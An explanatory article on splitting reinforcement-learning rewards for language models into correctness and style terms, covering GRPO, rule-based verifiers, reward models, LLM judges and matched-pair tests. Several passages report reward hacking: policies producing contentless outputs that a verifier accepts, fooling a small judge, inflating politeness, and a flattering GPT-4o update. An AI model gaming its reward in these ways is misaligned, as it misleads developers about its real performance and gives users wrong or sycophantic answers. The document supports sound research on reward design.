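# Separating correctness and style in reinforcement-learning rewards for language models

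## How a reward shapes what a model says

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in building a chat model. A training program has the model answer prompts, scores each answer, and adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers want the answers to be true, and also readable, courteous, and in the language of the question. Separating correctness from style means computing the score in two parts, one for whether the answer is right and one for how it reads, so that developers can decide how much each counts.

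Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through two other stages. In pre-training it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Both stages give the model a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives it only a score for a finished answer that it wrote itself.

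### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the model is updated to produce higher-rated responses more often and lower-rated ones less often. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and its rating is the reward.

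"Higher-rated" needs a comparison point, since a reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Training algorithms therefore convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

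$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model produces four rollouts for an arithmetic problem, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one rollout is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The same reward of 1 thus produces an advantage three times as large when one rollout is right as when three are. When all four rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

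Implementations differ in small ways. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and that the convention for the standard deviation varies. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation would turn the +1.73 above into +1.5 without changing any signs.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. To keep the steps small, GRPO clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. The program then samples fresh rollouts and repeats the process. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps to train the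 first version of its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

GRPO with one reward per answer gives every token in that answer the same advantage. If a rollout opens with an apology and ends with the right number, the update makes both more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the effect on apologies should mostly average out if they are unrelated to reward, but it will not if the reward itself favors them.

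The other property is that only relative differences between rewards within the group matter. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, changes no advantage. A score that is sensible on average can still push the policy the wrong way if it misranks the answers in a group.

### Where the number comes from

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), sorts rewards by source: rules and checks, learned reward models, and language models acting as judges.

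A verifier is a program, or sometimes a model, that checks whether an answer matches a reference or passes a test. For mathematics, DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, it used a compiler and a set of test cases. Checks like these don't reward style. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them takes resources and partly because it had seen reward hacking in long training runs, where the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good.

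A reward model is a model that has learned from preferences. People or AI systems look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model learns to give the winner y⁺ a higher number than the loser y⁻. In the standard formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two numbers determines the predicted chance that y⁺ wins:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

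If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance. The training data record which answer won but not why. If winning answers also tend to be longer, length predicts winning, and nothing in the formula discourages the reward model from using it. When DeepSeek built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs, it tried to prevent this by keeping the lengths of chosen and rejected answers comparable across the dataset.

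An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score answers, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. Its judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the training program rescales the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them, weighted by importance. A rubric lets a developer have the judge assess facts and tone separately, but it does not make the judge's scores reliable. Yang and colleagues list known weaknesses of judges, including a bias towards verbose answers and poor reliability on complex factual tasks.

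All of these reduce a rich judgement to very little output, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesize that this compression leads to reward hacking. Under human feedback, they argue, an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can earn reward because it reliably won approval in the training data. An AI judge passes on its own linguistic biases. A verifier checks only the end result, so a fabricated argument that reaches the right number earns full marks. The example below shows the effect of tone directly.

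### Two terms, and what belongs in each

The reward has a correctness term, C, which depends only on whether the answer does the task correctly, and a style term, S, which depends only on the answer's register, directness, warmth, length, format or language.

Register is the level and manner of language, such as formal, casual, warm or terse. A tax office's letter and a friend's text message can state the same fact in different registers. Directness is how soon and how plainly an answer states its point. It is different from confidence, since "Probably not, though I'd check the date" is direct but unsure. Confidence is partly a matter of content, because an answer that claims more certainty than the facts allow contains an error. C should account for that error.

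The word "only" makes both definitions strict. Rewriting an answer in a warmer tone with every claim intact should not change C, and replacing a true fact with a false one in the same sentence should not change S. Actual scorers meet this standard to varying degrees, and much of the published work measures how far they fall short. Most of that work varies length or formatting, which are easy to count and manipulate but are imperfect stand-ins for tone, since an answer of any length can be warm or curt.

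### One question, four answers

Suppose the prompt is "Was 1900 a leap year?" and the developer wants friendly answers that give a reason. The correct answer is no, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The table shows four rollouts with their scores on the two separate terms, along with a single overall score like one a reward model might give. The scores are invented for illustration, and the advantages are calculated from them with the GRPO formula.

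| Rollout | C | S | Single score | Advantage from single score | Advantage from C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and plain: "No." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.29 | +1 |
| Right and polished: "Good question! It wasn't, because 400 doesn't divide 1900." | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Wrong and plain: "Yes." | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.45 | −1 |
| Wrong and polished: "Good question! It was, because 4 divides 1900." | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.48 | −1 |

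The single score ranks the best and worst answers correctly, but it places a wrong, polished answer above a right, plain one. The update then makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. This may do little harm on an easy question, because the rollout reinforced most strongly is both right and polished. The harm is greater on hard questions. If a group has one right, plain answer scored 0.5 and three wrong, polished ones scored 0.7, the right answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one gets +0.58.

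A developer cannot recover separate correctness and style scores from a single combined score. A 0.7 might belong to a well-written wrong answer or to a slightly clumsy correct one, whereas a correctness score of C = 0 and a style score of S = 1 clearly indicate the former. GRPO still needs one advantage per rollout, so the two scores must eventually be combined, but a developer who has both can choose the rule for combining them. They can also track the average of each during training and notice if accuracy falls while the total reward rises.

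Reward models make this ranking mistake often. *RM-Bench* (2024) is a test built to expose it, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes how it works. Every right and every wrong answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type). Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons. The baseline reward model that Wang and colleagues trained scored the right answer higher in 87.6% of cases when the right answer had the richer style, in 70.6% when the styles matched, and in 42.4% when the wrong answer had the richer style, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The underlying answers are the same in all three conditions, so the drop of 45 points comes from presentation. The paper traces the bias to a likely origin in preference data, citing earlier measurements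 that people or AI raters chose the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs across open datasets, a mild preference that reward models amplified.

Other reward models show the same weakness. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on the hard condition, where the wrong answer has the richer style. Accuracies ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. The leading model in the original 2024 evaluation scored 46.6%. But the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series whose developers carefully curated preference data, reached 93.5% on the same condition. Most of the smaller models in the series scored between 55% and 70%, and one of them was the top scorer among the five that Liu and colleagues tested.

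There is less evidence on tone itself. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, list politeness with length and formatting among the superficial attributes that can influence a reward model, but their main experiments concern Markdown. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested was sensitive to the characteristic style of particular language models, though this effect accounted for only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average. That style includes word choice and layout as well as tone, so the figure does not isolate the effect of tone.

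A blended score also affects the policy. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on a single judge score averaged over seven criteria per prompt, some about content and some about phrasing or format. At the best checkpoint, the style, phrasing and format criteria had improved most, while some content and factual criteria remained unresolved. The experiment used only 402 prompts, and many of the style criteria may have been instructions the user actually gave. Still, the result is what one would expect if points for phrasing are easier to earn than points for facts and the reward gives them equal weight.

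### Training on several signals at once

Companies already combine reward signals. DeepSeek added a format reward to its accuracy reward with equal weight. Because its model had been mixing English and Chinese, it later added a language reward, the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance to make the output more readable. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives its rubric score a weight of 0.5 and splits the rest among format (0.2), citations (0.2) and search behaviour (0.1). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length as things a developer might reward besides correctness, citing 2026 reports by Microsoft AI and Xiaomi.

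Yang and colleagues find that current practice mostly combines rewards in a fixed weighted sum, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *GDPO* that developers typically apply GRPO directly to the total. OpenAI wrote that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that comes out of training. It listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers when choosing signals. It had just withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and the changes in that update included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

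## Scoring the answer without scoring its wording

Keeping the correctness term, C, independent of wording is hard even in arithmetic. The policy writes free text, while the reference is usually a short expression such as 42. A verifier program has to find the final answer in the text, put it into a standard form, and compare it with the reference. A right answer can fail at any of these steps because of its phrasing, and the verifier then marks it wrong, which is a false negative.

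### From free text to a 0 or a 1

Suppose the prompt is "A tank that holds 84 litres is half full. How many litres are in it?" and the reference answer is 42. The table shows how three simple verifiers, invented for illustration, would score five possible endings to a response.

| How the rollout ends | Read the box, match as text | Read the last number, match as text | Read the box, strip units, compare by value |
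|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{42}` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "There are 42 litres in it." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `\boxed{42 litres}` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `\boxed{84/2}` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "It has 42 litres, half of its 84." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five answers are right, but only the first gets full marks from every verifier, and the last gets nothing from any of them.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask models to mark the final answer with a box or a tag partly because the right number may also appear in the working. The program can then identify which occurrence is the answer. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends a strict extractor that returns nothing unless the text contains exactly one box, so a response that boxes its result in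 the working and again at the end gets no reward. Verma accepts this because the usual fallback, taking the last number in the text, almost always finds a number but often picks up an intermediate result.

A token limit can also distort the score. In one of Verma's evaluations, a model used up its 512-token limit on reasoning before it reached the box, and a fallback rule scored a number from the middle of its output, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit, thinking mode off, and a parser that read only the box, it scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the untrained model.

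Normalisation, the second step, removes differences in details such as currency signs, units, spacing and typesetting commands. Verifiers vary in how much they normalise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier in verl, an open-source training library, mostly matches strings. The reference answer needs processing too, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that parsing it directly can alter the expression. A correct answer may then be marked wrong because it doesn't match the altered reference.

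Comparing answers is difficult because the same quantity can be written in several ways. Verma gives the examples of 1/2 and 0.5, or 12 and 12.0. Huang and colleagues add 0.5π and 90° in geometry, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A program that evaluates expressions can match Verma's pairs fairly easily, but matching the angles and times requires some knowledge of what the question was about.

### A style reward that nobody wrote

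Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to all others, and it accepts 95% of correct answers written tersely but only 70% of those written conversationally. Correct conversational answers then earn 0.25 less reward on average than correct terse ones, even though the reward has no style term.

Wrong answers complicate this a little. For answers in style s, let p be the share that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average correctness reward is

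$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid s] = p_s\,a_s + (1-p_s)\,f_s$$

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer and both registers are equally accurate, conversational answers earn on average 0.25p less reward per rollout, where p is the fraction of problems the policy gets right. This hidden penalty grows as the policy improves, from 0.10 at 40% accuracy to 0.225 at 90%.

A grader's bias towards terse wording can also outweigh accuracy. If the grader accepts 70% of correct conversational answers, and those answers are right 90% of the time, their average reward is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it accepts 95% of correct terse answers, and those are right only 70% of the time, their average reward is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Training would favour the terse answers even though they are 20 percentage points less accurate.

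Group comparison makes the effect stronger on easy prompts. If eight rollouts are all correct, four terse and four conversational, a perfect verifier makes every advantage 0, which is fine because the policy already answers correctly. But if the verifier rejects one conversational answer, the group produces an update based entirely on wording. The mean reward falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation rises to 0.331, so the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

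A verifier that wrongly rejects correct answers equally often, however they are phrased, would slow training without favouring a register. The damage to style comes from differences in acceptance rates between registers. A developer can measure these by rewriting a few hundred correct answers in several registers, checking that the meaning is unchanged, and running all the versions through the verifier. Published measurements mostly concern notation, format and type of answer rather than tone.

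### How often verifiers reject right answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder sets. On general science questions, a widely used verifier from Hugging Face accepted 47% of the correct answers. The verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers from weaker models, apparently because the problems that only strong models solve tend to have answers that are hard to match. The same verifier may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers when the policy is stronger.

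Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *TinyV*, but it measures something else. They had two language models recheck 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them to be right, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. This is a share of rejections, so it depends on how many wrong answers the policy wrote. For example, if a verifier rejects 160 wrong answers and 100 of 840 right ones, 38.5% of its rejections are mistaken, but its false-negative rate is only 12%.

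The causes matter more here than the percentage. The most common was natural language in the policy's answer or in the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. The natural-language cases are probably the closest thing in the published data to a penalty on register. But every answer in the set had a box, so the problem was mostly the wording inside the box, not the chattiness of the prose around it.

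When answers are more elaborate, verifiers accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are objects such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They took 200 cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with Math-Verify, the Hugging Face verifier, and had two people label each case. The annotators agreed with each other on 168, and o3 was right in 94% of those. They labelled 93 of the 168 pairs as not equivalent, and o3 made only about ten mistakes in total, so Math-Verify must have wrongly accepted at least 83. The sample contains only disagreements, so it gives no overall error rate for either verifier. Still, the precision of over 99% that Huang and colleagues found on shorter answers does not seem to hold for these more elaborate ones.

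Xu and colleagues also tracked these errors during training. In GRPO runs on two 7-billion-parameter models, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives, and by the end 46.7% of prompts in one run and 50.5% in the other had produced at least one. Early in training, the verifier marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language-model labels did so for 35%. For the 15% of prompts that account for the difference, the policy had found a right answer but received no reward for it, even though the problems were hard enough for that answer to be a useful training signal.

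They also prove, under assumptions about how training progresses, that false negatives reduce how far the policy moves at each step. The proof does not show which phrasings the policy moves towards. Their measure of useful prompts has a similar gap, since it counts any group with mixed rewards as informative. That would include the group of eight right answers above, whose rewards are mixed only because of the verifier's mistake.

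### The zeros in RLAR

A model can lose its entire score on a test by marking its answers the wrong way. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with several reward systems on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. One test set, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), required "####" before the answer, while another, Hendrycks-MATH (competition problems), required a box around it. The table shows accuracy in percent before training, after training on each of three learned reward models, and after training on hand-picked rewards that used exact numeric matching for mathematics.

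| Reward used in training | GSM8K | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99 | 19.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | 0.00 | 35.80 |
| Seed-X reward model | 0.00 | 72.60 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version | 0.00 | 67.00 |
| Hand-picked rewards | 95.30 | 53.80 |

When Feng and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the three failing policies had put every answer in a box, including the answers to GSM8K. So the zeros show that these policies stopped following the instruction about the marker, and that the reward models did not penalise this enough to prevent it. The zeros are poor evidence about arithmetic, because a policy that solves 72.6% of competition problems can presumably solve some grade-school ones.

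The gains on Hendrycks-MATH may also partly reflect formatting. A policy that learns to box every answer will score higher under a grader that looks for boxed answers, even if its mathematics has not improved, and the starting score of 19.8% is low enough that this effect could be large. Rescoring the same outputs with a grader that accepts either marker would separate the effect of formatting from any improvement in mathematics.

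Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. That term may be too strong, because the policies could have ended up using the wrong marker without getting extra reward for it, as long as it wasn't penalized.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to loosen the rules. A developer can strip more units, accept more notations, or use the last number when the box is missing. Rules run fast and give consistent results, but they take expertise to write and never cover every case. Xu and colleagues sorted the failures they found into 31 subcategories. A good mathematics library handles many of these, though the Skywork report notes that Math-Verify can still go wrong on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. Loosening a rule also lets in some wrong answers. For example, a rule that strips units will accept "42 minutes" when the correct answer is 42 hours.

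Another option is to keep the strict rules and have a language model recheck only the answers they reject. This can't create new false negatives, but it can accept wrong answers and takes extra computing time. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to do this by recognising right answers in unfamiliar forms. Using it added 6% to the computation needed to train a policy. On a test of 250 questions with hard-to-match answers, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with TinyV scored 68.7%, against 58.6% with rules alone, a difference of about 25 questions. On three standard tests, two scores rose by a point or less and one fell by about a point. Xu and colleagues had chosen training questions on which the rules were known to fail, so the benefit would probably be smaller with an ordinary mixture of questions.

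Huang and colleagues got a similar result with an off-the-shelf model as the second stage. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. When they fine-tuned the second-stage verifier, it became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training iterations the policy was producing outputs with no mathematical content that the verifier accepted. The training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, and the best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of how reliable it will be when a policy is trained against it.

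The design of the verifier seems to matter more than its accuracy. In the same study, a model that gave only a verdict held up much better than models that wrote out their reasoning first, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. TinyV also gives only a verdict, although Xu and colleagues chose that for speed.

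A developer can also drop the rules and have a language model decide whether each answer means the same as the reference. This semantic matching can handle "There are 42 litres in it" with no marker, which makes it the most natural fit for conversational answers. With a strong model, it also works well on difficult answers. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best training results with a 120-billion-parameter verifier. But the model has to read every response, and a training step with 256 prompts and 32 rollouts each, the setting in most of their runs, requires 8,192 verdicts. The verdicts can also contradict one another. In Aggarwal and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, a model sometimes judged A equal to B and B equal to C, but A different from C.

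Small judges are riskier. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the true answer. The policy still learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its real accuracy collapsed. Changing the update rule to penalise large gradients prevented this in their experiment. Larger judges are harder to mislead, but judges of the same size can differ widely. In tests by Huang and colleagues, misleading inputs succeeded 1.2% of the time against a general 72-billion-parameter model and 12.0% of the time against a version of the same size specialised for mathematics.

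A developer who switches from strict rules to a lenient judge may replace a hidden reward for terse answers with one for persuasive answers, because false positives can depend on wording too. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers that are terse and 20% of wrong answers that come with a fluent explanation. If half of all answers are wrong, the explanatory style earns an average of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 more reward per rollout.

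The remaining remedy is to have the policy put its final answer in a fixed field and phrase everything else as it likes. The correctness score C depends only on the field, so the surrounding text can be warm or blunt without affecting C, while the style score S can depend on that text. A product can remove the field before a user sees the reply. For questions with short answers, this method comes closest to separating correctness from style, especially if the grader compares answers in the field by value and a second-stage verifier checks the ones it rejects.

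Scoring only a separate answer field has its own drawbacks. The policy must learn to fill in the right field, and the RLAR policies learned to fill in the wrong one. The reward doesn't check the prose, so a reply can tell the user 41 while the field contains 42. It also ignores hedges such as "I think", though they affect how confident the answer sounds. The method is also hard to apply to the many good questions that have no short answer.

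Developers often respond to that last problem by choosing questions that are easy to score, but training on them can leave a model worse at questions whose answers are harder to match. Xu and colleagues trained one policy on problems with simple answers and another on harder-to-match problems, using the same rule-based verifier. On their hard-to-match test, the first scored 53.0% and the second scored 58.6%. Multiple choice removes nearly all differences in how answers are worded, but it changes the task. When Aggarwal and colleagues took the answer options away from a set of mathematics and engineering problems, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%.

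### When form is part of the answer

Sometimes a change of form makes an answer wrong. A program with a missing bracket doesn't run, so it fails its tests even if the idea behind it is sound. Similarly, a tool call, which is a structured message that another program executes, does nothing if it doesn't parse. C should include these syntax requirements. Variable names and comments usually don't affect whether a program works, so they belong in S.

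A workable test is whether the change of form would make the answer unsuitable for the person or program that will use it. If a user asks for a time in minutes, "3 hours" falls short even though it equals 180 minutes. If the task is to factor x² − 1, a verifier that compares only values would wrongly accept "x² − 1" because it has the right value.

By this test, a box around a number is usually not part of correctness, because only the scoring program needs it. Ackermann and colleagues note that many developers, like DeepSeek, reward such markers through a separate format term, which they add to the correctness term. But if the correctness check can read only what is inside the box, a right answer without a box earns neither reward. If each term is worth 1, that answer scores 0 instead of 1, the same as a wrong answer without a box. The format requirement then gates the correctness reward,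 which some developers intend. To keep the terms separate, the correctness check must be able to read an unboxed answer, and the training log should record "no marker found" separately from "wrong value".

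## Scoring tone and directness without scoring the content

Tone has no reference answer for a verifier to check against. *Behavior Rewards*, a glossary entry on a software developer's website, describes the usual substitute, in which the developer writes down the wanted behaviour and a judge scores how closely each transcript matches it. Simpler scorers count words or identify the language. The facts of an answer shouldn't affect the style term, S. But scorers that detect more of an answer's tone generally detect more of its content too, so it is hardest to keep content from affecting the scores of the subtlest ones.

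### Counts and classifiers

The simplest style scorer counts tokens, headings or exclamation marks. It doesn't check facts, so content affects the score only where it correlates with the features being counted. In *RM-Bench*, the right detailed plain-text answers to chat questions average 351 tokens and the wrong ones 406, so a reward for brevity would tend to favour the right answers. On problems that need a long derivation, it would probably favour wrong answers.

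Word lists get a little closer to tone. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges ("might", "perhaps", "probably") and boosters ("clearly", "definitely") from two lists. Its program matches whole words, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe", and it skips a match if a negation such as "not" appears in the three tokens before it. The paper uses these counts for analysis, not as a reward. A reward that penalized hedges this way would penalize "She could swim at four", which contains a listed hedge but expresses no doubt, and a policy that loses points for "perhaps" can learn to write "as far as anyone knows" instead.

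A program can also help measure directness by finding the first sentence of the reply that states the final answer. It should search for the policy's own final answer rather than the reference answer, so that equally direct replies get the same score whether or not they are correct. It should skip any reasoning the policy writes before its reply, since otherwise the reward would push the policy to commit to an answer before working it out.

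Language identification is probably the cleanest style scorer in regular use, because a translation can keep every fact. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, trained two small models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French. A classifier called fastText reads the text and returns a score for the target language. The program runs it separately on the reasoning and on the rest of the output, leaves out the boxed answer, and combines the two scores:

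$$S = 0.6\,s_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{output}}$$

If the reasoning scores 0.95 and the output 0.50, S is 0.77. The style scorer doesn't see the boxed answer, which determines correctness. Content can still affect the style score, because a German answer may need an English name, quotation or technical term that lowers it.

After reinforcement learning, all eight combinations of model and language produced 100% of their reasoning in the target language. The effect on accuracy was mixed. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5% on German tests while it still reasoned in English, 55.8% after supervised fine-tuning on German reasoning, and 63.7% after reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Spanish, the same three figures were 69.9%, 51.7% and 57.6%. The reward combined terms for accuracy, language, format and repetition, so these figures don't isolate the language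 term's effect on accuracy.

### A judge with a rubric

Counting features of the text cannot show whether a reply to a bereaved customer is too brisk. An LLM judge can make a fair attempt by scoring the reply against a rubric, but because it reads the whole answer, it may give a lower tone score to a reply that contains a mistake.

A tone judge usually has no reference answer, so if content affects its score, it adds a second reward for answers that look right, including fluent wrong ones. The tone score S also no longer measures tone alone. If its average rises during training, the developer can't tell whether the replies became warmer or merely more convincing.

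A rubric item is easier to check when it names a specific feature, such as "the reply opens with an apology", than when it requires an overall verdict, such as "the tone is appropriate". *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) takes the specific approach to uncertainty. Its prompt tells Gemini 3 Flash to locate every word or phrase that expresses a degree of belief, and the metric is a count. A developer can audit the quoted phrases directly, which isn't possible with a score such as 7 out of 10. Extraction also catches variations in wording that a fixed list of hedges misses, though the judge still decides what counts as a hedge.

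Narrow criteria are also easy to overshoot. *Behavior Rewards* warns that rewarding politeness produces grovelling filler, and that rewarding thoroughness fills answers with hedges nobody reads. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues lists "politeness inflation" among the ways a policy exploits surface features, which are easier to produce than better reasoning. A criterion with a ceiling, such as "greets the user at most once", leaves less room for inflation than one that rewards every courtesy.

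Style can also contaminate quality scores when a rubric meant for quality includes style criteria the user never asked for. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested this by keeping the better answer concise and changing only the presentation of the worse one. Rubric-based verdicts generally became less accurate when the worse answer was made longer or given Markdown, with the sharpest drops in chat and safety. Accuracy still fell, but by less, when the rubric was generated with the help of alternative responses.

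### A reward model with two outputs

An ordinary reward model ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of the answer into one number. *ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, widens that layer to output two numbers, r^Q for quality and r^L for length. The model is trained on the same preference pairs as before, so that the sum of the two numbers predicts which answer won.

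Nothing in that setup would keep length out of the quality output. *ODIN* therefore adds a penalty, in which L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch:

$$\left|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\right| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality output, r^Q, has a correlation of 0 with length and the length output, r^L, has a correlation of 1. During reinforcement learning, the developer uses only r^Q. According to the paper, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies scored better at a given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the latter had a larger tuning budget and used tricks such as capping the reward or subtracting a penalty for length.

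However, pushing the correlation to zero can also remove credit for real quality. If the longer answers in a batch are better because they cover more of the question, the penalty moves credit for that coverage from r^Q to r^L, which the developer then discards.

The more serious obstacle for tone is supervision. *ODIN* can separate length because a program can count tokens, and the paper points out that every output except one needs its own signal of this kind. A warmth output would need answers labelled for warmth, and the people or judges labelling them may already mix warmth with correctness. Even with length removed, r^Q still contains whatever else the raters liked, including politeness and formatting, so it is not a correctness term.

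### The matched-pair test

A developer can measure contamination in any of these scorers with one procedure. Take questions with known answers and write a right and a wrong answer to each. Rewrite both in several registers, check that every claim survived the rewriting, and score all the versions. Suppose a judge told to score only warmth produces these averages, which are invented for illustration:

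| | Warm wording | Curt wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The judge's score rises by 0.45 on average when the wording changes from curt to warm, as intended, but it also rises by 0.15 when the answer changes from wrong to right, which should have no effect. This unwanted effect is larger for warm answers (0.20) than for curt ones (0.10), so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove it.

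The most informative comparison is between the warm wrong answer and the curt right one. A style scorer should always rank the warm wrong answer higher, and a correctness scorer should do the reverse. Each scorer's error rate is the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The judge in the table passes this test on its averages, 0.70 against 0.40, despite its leak, so a developer needs to check the size of the gaps as well as the order.

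*RM-Bench* made this design the standard for correctness in 2024. GPT-4o wrote the answers, except for the harmful replies to dangerous requests, which came from an uncensored model. For chat questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had a right one and a wrong one, checking each against the known solution or with tests. GPT-4o then stripped the Markdown from each answer and summarised the result to make the short version.

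In one of its examples, a reward model barely penalized a factual error. It gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

*RM-Bench* doesn't hold the facts fixed as strictly as a test of style requires. Its short chat answers average 40 tokens, against 351 for the correct detailed ones, so the short answers must leave something out. Some of the apparent bias towards long answers may therefore be a reasonable preference for more information. Comparing plain text with Markdown separates style from content better, since GPT-4o was told to leave the content unchanged. Neither comparison varies warmth or directness, so *RM-Bench* scores provide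 little evidence about tone.

Rewriting can also introduce new style differences, for instance if the wrong answers share a turn of phrase. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes two checks that would work for any matched set. The first is to train a simple classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using only style features. If it does much better than chance, the styles don't match. The second is to have a different model paraphrase every answer and see whether the reward models' judgments stay the same.

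Reward models often score the same content differently when its wording changes. *reWordBench* changed the inputs to leading reward models in ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking, and accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions. It also helped with kinds of rewriting that were not in the training data, which suggests the model learned something broader than the paraphrases it was trained on.

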